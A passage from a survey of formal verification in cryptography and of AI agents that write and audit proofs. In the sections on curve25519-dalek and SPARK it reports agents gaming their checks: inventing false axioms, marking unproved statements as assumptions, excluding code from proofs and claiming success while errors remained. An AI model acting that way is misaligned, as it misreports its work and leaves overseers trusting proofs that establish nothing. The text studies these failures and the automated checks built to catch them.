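Neither weakness was exploitable in Signal. The researchers defined the missing property and proved that Kyber has it, then helped revise the specification and verified each change. Finding the weaknesses took both people and tools. For instance, ProVerif can find a confusion between two encodings only if somebody has built a model in which the two can coincide.

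### What mechanization costs

How long a machine-checked proof takes depends partly on decisions made before the proof begins. Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Hard Can It Be to Formalize a Proof?* by writing one proof in three styles. The proof shows that CryptoBox is secure if its two components are secure. The first component lets two people compute a shared key, each using their own secret key and the other's public key, without exchanging messages. The second encrypts and authenticates messages under that key.

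In the traditional style, which follows Bellare and Rogaway, a program describes the whole attack, and each step of the proof changes that program. A newer style, called state-separating proofs, divides the program into packages, each with its own private memory. Each step replaces one package with an idealized version and leaves the others unchanged. The third style blends the two to avoid difficulties the researchers expected in EasyCrypt.

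They conclude that the style of the definitions affects how complex the proof is, and that the best style depends on what the writer wants from the proof. They argue that the same is true of detailed paper proofs. Some of the work of mechanization is therefore writing out an argument in full, which a short paper proof doesn't require.

In *ShannonProver*, Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) put the effort for earlier EasyCrypt proofs of standardized schemes, including CMAC, at several person-weeks to several person-months. The proof of ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber, took more than ten experts one or two years. The figure for the encryption scheme ChaCha20-Poly1305, a few person-months, is an estimate based on the size of the proof, because the actual effort can no longer be recovered.

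### AI agents that write EasyCrypt proofs

ShannonProver is a system of AI agents that takes over most of this work. A cryptographer writes the formal specification and the main theorem. A decomposer agent then breaks the theorem into intermediate games and lemmas, and a lemma prover agent tries to prove each lemma in EasyCrypt. If the prover fails, it reports back, and the decomposer revises or splits the lemma. The decomposer can submit several lemmas at once, which quickly shows whether a plan works.

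Given the specification and the theorem, ShannonProver completed a proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305 in about five hours. Its proof for MEE-CBC, an older encryption method, took two hours, whereas experts had spent a few person-weeks on theirs. These comparisons somewhat overstate the system's advantage. The human figures may include work on the specification, and the experts had already shown that both theorems were provable. Their published proofs could also have been in the models' training data. As a harder test, Ma and colleagues' benchmark includes proofs from a collection that had not been online before.

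They first tried letting an agent work with EasyCrypt directly. This worked for simple textbook schemes but failed on large proofs, often because the agent lacked the right information at the right moment. In one kind of failure, the agent expanded a procedure into its individual instructions because this visibly changed the goal. It could then no longer use an existing lemma about the whole procedure and had to reprove the lemma's content. In another, the agent chose the correct lemma but wrote the command in a form that EasyCrypt rejected. After a few rejections, it abandoned the lemma for a worse strategy.

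ShannonProver addresses these failures with an ordinary program that works out which lemmas apply at each point and fills in the details that the current goal determines. The agent still chooses the strategy. A second program supervises several agents on different branches of the proof. It replaces an agent that stalls and records dead ends so that no other agent repeats them. Other researchers have built agents for Lean. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a system that can work alone or with a human expert.

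EasyCrypt rejects an agent's invalid steps, so ShannonProver would get stuck on a false lemma. But it may also get stuck on a true lemma that is too hard, so it cannot reliably detect flawed paper proofs.

People must still read the formal statements in any machine-checked proof. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check a cryptography paper in Lean. Reviewing a full protocol could mean auditing a thousand lines of definitions and theorems, but Succinct found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. To help its reviewers, Succinct had Claude lay out the English theorems beside the formal ones.

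### AI as a reader of paper proofs

AI systems can also look for mistakes in a paper proof without translating it. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, discusses a case in which Google researchers used Gemini as an adversarial reviewer of a 2025 preprint by Guan and Yogev. The preprint claimed to construct SNARGs, which are short proofs that a long computation was done correctly, from a standard hardness assumption. This would have been a major advance.

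Gemini found that a definition required a certain consistency property to hold always, but the construction achieved it only with high probability. This difference can break a scheme's security, because an attacker may be able to search for the rare exceptions. In this case it invalidated the main result, and the authors acknowledged the problem. People confirmed the flaw after Gemini found it, the reverse of what happened with SPHINCS+.

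Mohnblatt, writing for the security firm zkSecurity, asked whether the method would work on a large sample of papers and how many false alarms it would raise, neither of which can be determined from one success.

False alarms are a particular problem for proofs. An AI agent that looks for security holes in software can confirm a finding by crashing the program, but an expert has to judge an alleged gap in a proof. Zhou and colleagues designed their auditing system, A0, around this difficulty (*Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, 2026). They wrote down what counts as success in three "books": an audit playbook on how to search, an answerbook of the known flaws in each case, and a grading playbook on how much credit a finding deserves. When A0 reports something the books do not cover, experts decide whether it is right, and the researchers update the books.

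This gives A0 a clearer target than a general request to find mistakes. It also makes A0's results depend on the quality of the answerbook, which can at first list only flaws already recognized, so a correct new finding may look like a false alarm until an expert studies it.

*Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* describes a system that maps how a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another, checks individual steps, and searches for counterexamples. The researchers tested it on papers with both natural errors and errors they had inserted. *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that inserted errors can differ from those mathematicians make, and that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless misprints. Good results on inserted errors may therefore not carry over to real papers.

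A report of no errors is weak evidence that a proof is right. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an algebra manuscript whose proof GPT-6 Pro had drafted. The reviewing system OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further AI reviews found no errors in the repaired proof, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it.

Agents can avoid the problem of judgment by attacking a scheme instead of reviewing its proof. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports eight published constructions that fail at their stated parameters or claims. One is a commitment scheme that should bind its user to a single message but can be opened to any message. Another is a signature scheme's hash function that gives two readable messages of equal length the same value. In all eight cases, the construction exposes something it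 was supposed to hide, or its analysis uses the wrong probability distribution. The underlying problem may still be hard. Each finding comes with an example that anyone can check by running code.

### How often paper proofs are wrong

There is no reliable estimate of how often cryptographic paper proofs are wrong, because nobody appears to have rechecked a random sample of them. The available samples come from other fields or were chosen in ways that bias the estimate.

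| Sample | How chosen | Any flaw | Flaw that changed the theorem | Attack or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 mechanized proofs: clock synchronization, Algorithm Z, full-domain hash (two), CBC-MAC variants, HPKE's key encapsulation, Dilithium | Prominent cases, some prominent because of their errors | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* | A team stated a theorem from each in Lean | At least 7 | 7, mostly trivial | Not applicable |
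| "A few dozen" mathematics papers, Castillo-Ramirez | One mathematician's research interests | At least 5 | Some of the 5 | Not applicable |
| 11 AI-generated mathematics preprints from OpenAI | A set that the company released | 11 | No main conclusion | Not applicable |
| 11 cryptographic constructions, Naskrecki | Reported targets of a search for attacks | At least 8 | 8 | Up to 8 |

Three theorems in the first row changed. The clock proof needed a new assumption, the theorem about Algorithm Z was false, and the bound for Dilithium needed extra terms. The count excludes the missing 1 in the bound for full-domain hash. The row leaves out SPHINCS+ because readers had found the flaw in its proof years before anybody mechanized it.

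The second row comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians wrote the 50 theorems in Lean and reviewed them, and AI models then compared each formal statement with the original paper. In seven cases, the original paper had omitted an assumption without which the theorem is false. In 11 others, the mistake was in the formal version.

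If the 50 papers were a random draw from similar papers, chance alone would leave considerable uncertainty about the true rate. With p = 7/50 = 0.14, n = 50 and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from 7% to 26%. This is an estimate of how often a theorem in a leading mathematics journal is false as printed, usually for a trivial reason. It does not measure how often the proofs are wrong, because the audit examined only the statements.

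By October 2026, AI systems had produced Lean proofs of 40 of the same project's 50 statements. At most ten of the corrected theorems could therefore still be false, and there was no particular reason to think that any were. However, the new proofs do not show that the printed ones were right.

The third row comes from Castillo-Ramirez (2026), *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*. He had AI check papers in his own areas, and all five mistakes it flagged were real. One was in a paper of his own, and his coauthor had already noticed it. Other flags were counterexamples to stated theorems. He says he can often verify a flag in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He does not know how many mistakes the AI missed.

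*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one of the OpenAI preprints, including mistakes that OpenAI's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. The preprints contained long, new arguments on central problems, so they provide little evidence about older proofs by people.

Several biases make the error rate look too high. Researchers are more likely to recheck a proof if it is complicated or if they already doubt it. A mechanization that finds an error attracts more attention than one that confirms the proof. Naskrecki was searching for constructions that break, and the three unsuccessful targets may not include every construction that the agents tried and abandoned.

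Other biases make errors look rarer than they are. A count of known errors omits those nobody has found. People tend to mechanize important schemes whose proofs many experts have already read, and rarely spend months on an obscure conference paper. Someone who mechanizes a result by a different route may miss a flaw in the original proof, and small repairs may go unreported.

The evidence therefore leaves a very wide range for the share of cryptographic proofs that are flawed. The flawed proofs that Koblitz and Menezes collected are probably less than 1% of those published over the same years, but most of the others have never been thoroughly rechecked. Of the seven mechanized proofs, six (86%) had some flaw, three had one that changed the theorem, and one described something that did not work. The share with any flaw is probably much nearer 86% than 1%, since even the well-studied proofs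 behind CMAC and HPKE contained mistakes. The share that conceal an attack is probably much nearer 1%, because most rechecks ended with a repaired proof and an unchanged scheme, and errors that lead to published attacks are the least likely to go unnoticed.

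## 2026: Errors that survive machine checking, and proofs written by AI

Cryspen, the company that wrote Bert13, also develops libcrux, a Rust library of cryptographic algorithms, and hpke-rs, which implements the HPKE standard for public-key encryption. Cryspen has machine-checked proofs for some modules in libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the mechanism that keeps replacing a conversation's keys.

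### A counter in unverified code

An HPKE sender can encrypt many messages under one key and computes a fresh nonce for each from a message counter. In hpke-rs the counter was a 32-bit number. Rust programs built for testing stop when such a number overflows, but programs built for release normally continue from zero. After 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, a sender in a release build would start repeating nonces without warning.

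Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes what happens when a nonce repeats. With ChaCha20-Poly1305, an attacker can recover message text because the two messages share a keystream, as in the attack on WPA2. With AES-GCM, the attacker also learns the authentication key and can forge messages. A sender would need about 50 days at 1,000 messages a second before repeating a nonce, so few sessions were in danger. Proofs about the ciphers would not have revealed the fault, since they assume that callers never repeat a nonce.

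### A wrong constant in the specification

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, the sender shortens some of them to d bits. The receiver expands a shortened number y by multiplying it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounding. A program can do the rounding by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder:

⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's formal specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The developer had apparently copied 1,664 from shortening, where it is the right constant because shortening divides by 3,329. For d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 208 but the specification gave 312. For four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses, the standard and the specification disagree on every input. For d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of 2,048 inputs, although Symbolic Software writes that they disagree on all inputs.

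The Rust code had the right constant, so nobody received wrong results. An attempt to prove that the code met the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But Cryspen's build settings made F\* accept the proofs of the relevant module without checking them, while the project's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

Two more errors in the ML-KEM files survived in the same way. The specification of encryption left out a step that the code performs correctly, and a lemma stated that a function producing 12-bit numbers produces only 0 or 1. A developer had added the false lemma to replace a placeholder for a missing proof. The build skipped slow proofs by default, including the lemma's, and Symbolic Software found no automatic test that enabled them.

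Kobeissi counts these three as errors in verified code, but no machine had checked the proofs that would have exposed them. In the fourth case, a wrong specification of multiplication for the signature scheme ML-DSA undermined proofs that relied on axioms. A proof assistant accepts axioms without proof, so it cannot detect a false one.

### Cryspen's reply and the comparison with Amazon

Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* in February, after Symbolic Software had published the first group of bugs but before it published the errors in the specification and proofs. He acknowledged two bugs, one of them his own, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also pointed out that libcrux was still a pre-release library and that its documentation listed which parts had proofs. Cryspen had started revising that documentation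 to make the limits clearer.

His main argument is that proofs rule out whole classes of bugs, so testers can concentrate on code without proofs. He cites HACL\*, an older library he worked on, which has 245,000 lines of verified F\* code and 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to each platform. In nine years of use, its developers found errors in the specifications twice, and users found bugs in the C more often than that. This supports his argument well, because the C is such a small part of the library. But he also wrote that every change to Cryspen's code had to pass verification again before developers merged it, and the skipped modules show that this was not true of all of libcrux.

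Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, so he has the same commercial interest here as in the dispute over Bertie. But the firm gives the file and line for each of the three errors in the ML-KEM proofs.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure in both, at the boundary between proved and unproved code. The projects differed in how systematically they documented that boundary, whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. By this account, the boundary causes trouble in any verified library, but developers can improve how they manage and describe it.

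Errors can also enter when code is translated into the prover's language. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust into F\*. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) wrote five programs that compile, pass their tests and go through hax without a warning, yet contain a security hole. In some, the F\* version behaves differently from the Rust original. Others use a feature of hax to insert a fact that nobody has proved. Kobeissi built these programs as demonstrations, so they show what a careless or dishonest programmer could get past hax, but are not evidence of holes in libcrux itself.

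Signal's own engineers now maintain some proofs made with hax. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, these proofs run after every code change but cover only the core of the new post-quantum ratchet, and the Signal codebase is still some way from being fully verified.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) that AI agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. The system, AlphaProof Code, works on the compiled program, so its conclusions do not depend on the compiler being correct. The seL4 project avoids the same dependence by checking the compiler's output separately.

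Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's description of the process.

1. Researchers and several AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
2. Agents running Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs in Lean.
3. The agents audited the result and marked 1% of the codebase for people to review.

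The whole project took four weeks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines. If the 1% refers to those lines, people had about 65,000 to review, more than seven times the length of seL4's C code. The agents also chose those lines. Lean would reject a false step anywhere in the proof, but a misleading definition that the agents failed to mark might have escaped review.

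The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined. To test the method, they put two long-fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that in both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence of a bug than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, because agents can fail for many reasons. The proofs also show that the specification was strong enough to exclude those two bugs. But the researchers knew about both in advance, and the specification may still permit others.

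The proof covers a small program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages through Signal's library, libsignal. EconoTimes notes that it does not cover all of libsignal, so group conversations and the app itself are outside the proof. The proof also excludes the phone's operating system and any other software that can read a message before Signal encrypts it. The earlier analysis of PQXDH examined the design of Signal's handshake, whereas AlphaProof Code examined compiled code, where a programming mistake can undo a sound design.

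### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic chose a simpler property and many more programs. With the verification company Theorem, it used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Google's OSS-Fuzz project was already fuzzing all of them, which means running each library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash.

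A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. It names an entry point, where input reaches the library, and counts a crash as a failure. Anthropic automatically converted such tests into formal statements about every input instead of a sample. As described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements require the program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of an assertion, which is a condition the programmer wrote into the code.

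The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, which is good evidence that proof adds something even to very heavy testing.

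The specification is so simple that it is hard to get wrong, but it guarantees little. A library that misread every file it opened would satisfy it as long as the library never crashed. In one case Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to a model of Linux on RISC-V processors, but most phones and personal computers have Arm or x86 processors and run different compiled code.

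Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the model. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying that this work still needs specialists, but the failures of other AI-written proofs support their argument.

### Invented axioms

Signal also uses curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic curves. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) removed the proofs from a verified copy of the library and had an AI agent write new ones for the 1,178 gaps. Verus, a verifier for Rust, checked the results. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had completed 97.1% of the library.

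Sun and colleagues then audited the library by hand. They found that 11 of the "proofs" relied on axioms the agent had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false. Another five proofs passed on their own but broke proofs in other modules.

Each axiom the agent invented described an output without relating it to the input. The worst one concerned a function that compresses a point on the curve into a string of bytes. According to the axiom, every string of bytes is the compression of every point. Anyone who accepts that can "prove" the function correct whatever it computes.

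When Sun and colleagues gave the model a fresh session, it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so the task was not too hard for it. They blame long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record and its work deteriorated. They also blame how they had set the rules. The prompt told the agent not to add axioms or break other modules, but the agent did both. An automatic check enforced a third rule, against changing the specification, and that rule held for all 451 rounds.

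The final system, CryptoProver, enforces all its rules automatically. After each round, it runs Verus and eight other checks.

| Subject of the check | CryptoProver rejects the round if the agent has |
|---|---|
| Gaps | left as many gaps as before |
| Axioms | added an axiom |
| Specification | changed the statement it had to prove |
| Other modules | broken a proof in another file that it edited |
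| Tools | edited the checks or the verifier's settings |
| History | looked for the original proof in earlier versions of the code |
| Fixed files | edited a file that people had declared off limits |
| Bypasses | used a command that makes Verus accept a statement without proof |

People write the contracts that state what each of the library's public functions must guarantee its callers, and the agent cannot change them. The agent may write its own intermediate statements between those contracts and the trusted mathematics. If an intermediate statement is too weak, Verus cannot derive the public contracts from it, so proving something trivial does not help the agent.

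With these checks, Claude Fable 5 wrote all the intermediate statements and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467, using only axioms already in the library. Without CryptoProver, the same model stopped after 7.4 hours, at a cost of $1,117, and claimed success although five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. Each figure comes from a single run, and Sun and colleagues had tuned their checks on this same library, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. They also caution that the checks block only the kinds of cheating they thought of.

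The final check has to cover all the proofs together. In one experiment, CryptoProver divided 23 lemmas from one file among several agents, which proved 11 of them separately. When it combined the proofs, Verus rejected the file because some lemmas depended on one another in a circle.

### Faults that passed every obligation

An agent can also follow every rule and still produce a program that does not work. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. The tool GNATprove broke the proof into 49,280 small statements, called obligations, and proved them all. For most of the software, including every network protocol, this ruled out only run-time errors such as overflows, not incorrect results.

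One of the protocols was SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. SSH derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order: a shared secret K, a hash H of the handshake, a letter X indicating the key's purpose, and a session identifier. The agent put X before H. The handshake still succeeded, because it depends only on H, but the first encrypted packet failed when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, the standard implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without trouble, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

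Another fault was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme that packs message bits into numbers. The code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. GNATprove did not detect the fault, and the code matched the official test values for the smallest version. The fault was found when the code failed to match the test values for the larger versions.

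Philipp's agent also cheated when it got stuck. It marked statements it could not prove as assumptions, which made GNATprove accept them, and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and forbade it, but the agent then excluded pieces of code from the proof. He could not ban all exclusions, because code that handles network connections has to be outside the proof. He still relies on people to catch the improper ones, whereas CryptoProver could automate its rule about axioms.

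### Verified programs with nothing to prove

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how little an accepted proof may establish. They ran a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 simple programming tasks, ten times each. In this method, an AI model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then translates it into Python. Dafny programmers use a postcondition to state what must be true of a function's result.

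Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues built a stricter method that requires such a postcondition in every program. When they used it to write Rust, between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

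Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, Dafny accepts a function that always returns 0, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

The 1.9% figure understates how many of the proofs are meaningful, because it excludes good postconditions written directly into the function. The fairer figure is 5.3%, the share of accepted programs that had any postcondition. The published method is also not to blame for what Dafny left unproved, because the example in its prompt contains no postcondition and the model was following instructions. Readers are mistaken if they take 99.1% as the share of programs proved correct.

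### Finding weak specifications and false assumptions

The simplest way to check axioms is to list all those a proof depends on and compare them with a list that people have approved. CryptoProver does this after each round, and Lean has a command that prints the first list.

A proof can also pass because its assumptions contradict one another, since a contradiction implies every statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case from a project in which AI agents formalize results from a handbook of mathematical functions. One formal statement looked right when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but its assumptions could not all be true. The researchers now test for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless one and running the proof again. If the proof still passes, its assumptions most likely contradict one another.

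The verifier Kani catches a simpler version of the fault. If a Rust programmer or an AI agent gives a function the precondition "false", which no input satisfies, any promise about the function holds. Kani checks whether execution can reach each condition in the code, and *KaPilot* (2026), a system that has AI models write such conditions, uses this check to reject empty ones. A similar fault occurs in model checking, where the property "every alarm gets an answer within a second" holds if no alarm ever sounds in the model. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that Beer and colleagues showed in 2001 how to detect this efficiently, and that commercial model checkers now do so routinely.

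Mutation tests whether a specification is strong enough. Somebody deliberately breaks the program and reruns the verification, which should now fail. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification this way, and DeepMind's test with the two old Signal bugs uses the same method. One can also apply the postcondition to answers known to be wrong, without changing the program. In the largest-number example, the postcondition accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, so it is too weak. Mutation finds only the weaknesses that somebody thinks to test for.

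Checking the code against official test values and connecting it to other people's software catches mistakes that the specification shares with the code, as happened with FrodoKEM and SSH. Somebody must still compare the specification with the standard or the intention behind it. Philipp calls this comparison the human's main duty, and Symbolic Software found the wrong constant in ML-KEM this way.

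### Do proofs need human readers?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that no formal check could replace readers. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticizing it, generalizing it and using it in other work. They thought program verifications were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way, so people would not come to believe them as they believe theorems.

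DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. They give three reasons why the Lean proofs do not settle the argument.

- The formal definitions may be wrong. Euler proved that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. It took another hundred years of argument to find the definition that excludes such cases.
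- The checker is itself software, and it runs on other software. During 2026 Lean accepted false AI-written proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted them too. If one false lemma gets into a shared library, anything can follow from it.
- A proof that nobody can read conveys only that the theorem is true. Mathematicians value proofs mostly for ideas they can use elsewhere.

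DeMillo and Lipton, who do not want to ban Lean proofs, challenge AI companies to pick one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience.

Their argument about definitions is the strongest, and the empty Dafny proofs and the errors in ML-KEM's specification support it. But it also applies to paper proofs, as the definition of a forgery in the OCB2 paper shows, and a machine-checked proof at least leaves reviewers much less to read.

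The process they want to protect also suffers from the scarcity of human attention, as the unnoticed errors in the clock-synchronization proof showed. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that programmers increasingly run code that AI agents wrote and that no person fully understands. When such code has no formal proof, often no one has read it carefully either.

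The argument about the checker has become stronger since AI agents started writing proofs. People are unlikely to find by accident a bug that lets a false theorem pass. But an agent tries whatever the checker will accept, as the invented axioms show, and may find a bug that no person would. Checking a proof with a second program helps unless both programs have the same weakness, as Lean and Nanoda did. DeMillo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts because of errors. This counts against machine checking only if those manuscripts were among the 162 with Lean proofs, and DeMillo and Lipton do not say that any were. They are wrong to predict that provers will always report failure on interesting theorems, since seL4's proof passed in 2009.

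How much a proof's readability matters depends on what people want from the proof. Mathematicians want ideas, but someone who sends a message through Signal wants only to know that the theorem is true and covers the right thing. Maintainers of a verified library are somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues compared human proofs for curve25519-dalek with an agent's and found that the agent's proofs were 16% shorter but harder to follow, because they left more of the algebra to an automatic solver. When such a proof fails after a change to the code, the error message may not show which step went wrong. Maintainers may decide it is cheaper to pay a few hundred dollars for an agent to write a new proof.

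## 2023 to 2026: Proposals for AI systems with proved safety guarantees

The software proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026 are about programs with a specific job, such as encrypting a message or reading a file. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed proving a much broader claim, that an AI system will not cause serious harm even if it is more capable than its operators and nobody understands how it works inside. They think testing cannot give enough assurance. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

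### Provably compliant systems

In 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed building AI and the machines it controls from "provably compliant systems". A year later they and 15 other researchers set out a wider framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which also summarizes the 2023 proposal.

The proposal starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines they ran on. Engineers would first build simple parts, such as sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any failure or tampering. They would then combine the parts into larger systems, whose proofs build on the proofs for the parts. Early products might include a DNA synthesizer that cannot make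 certain pathogens, an AI chip that works only in a permitted place, and a sensor that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it.

For the AI itself, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest replacing neural networks, at least in key modules, with ordinary programs with proofs. An AI system could write such a program directly. Alternatively, researchers could train a network, use automated tools to extract the algorithm it learned, and turn that algorithm into verified code.

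### World model, specification and verifier

The 2024 framework, guaranteed safe AI, allows developers to keep the neural network. It adds three components.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a numerical bound, that the AI or one of its outputs meets the specification in that model.

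For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model might describe how voltages respond when the AI switches a line on or off. The specification might require that voltages stay within safe limits for the next hour with at least 99.999% probability. The verifier would then have to show that the AI's plan meets this requirement in the model. Without a world model, the verifier could establish only facts about the output itself, such as that a command has the right format.

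The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it cannot be exact, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. This is the hardest condition to meet, because any relevant effect the modellers leave out is a model error.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row are not equivalent.

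| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against scientists' own models | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
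| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Fuzzing that uses only the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
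| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, concentrated on likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

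They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. Level 10 reflects DeMillo and Lipton's wish for readable proofs, but they say in a footnote that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people can trust the checker instead.

A guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a proof covers the next n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula requires that ε bound the probability of error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall error rate at each step, the guarantee is 1 − nε, which is still 90% for 100 steps but zero for 1,000. Somebody must also justify the value of ε for the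 actions the AI will choose, which may be unlike any the modellers have tested.

### Networks, programs and actions

A "guarantee" for AI can mean a proof about a neural network, about a program an AI has written, or about a single action an AI is about to take.

Proofs about neural networks are the most difficult. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing library used by about a million programmers, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Tools that treat the parameters as exact real numbers also leave out computer rounding, so their results may not apply to the actual model.

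Networks that control machines are more promising, because engineers can describe the machine's possible states mathematically. They can then look for a barrier function, a formula B that assigns a number to each state. B must be at most zero in every starting state and positive in every dangerous one, and no step may take the system from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is positive. If such a B exists, it certifies that the system can never reach a dangerous state. The condition that B is at most zero is an invariant, like those in the consensus proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann proposes letting AI search for such certificates while a small trusted program checks them.

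A proof about a program written by an AI establishes nothing about the AI itself, since an untrustworthy model can write a correct program that the proof assistant will accept. Proofs of this kind have advanced fastest. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one formal-methods specialist, using AI agents on consumer subscriptions, built a system in five weeks, from the application down to a finished chip design, with every layer verified to a stated degree.

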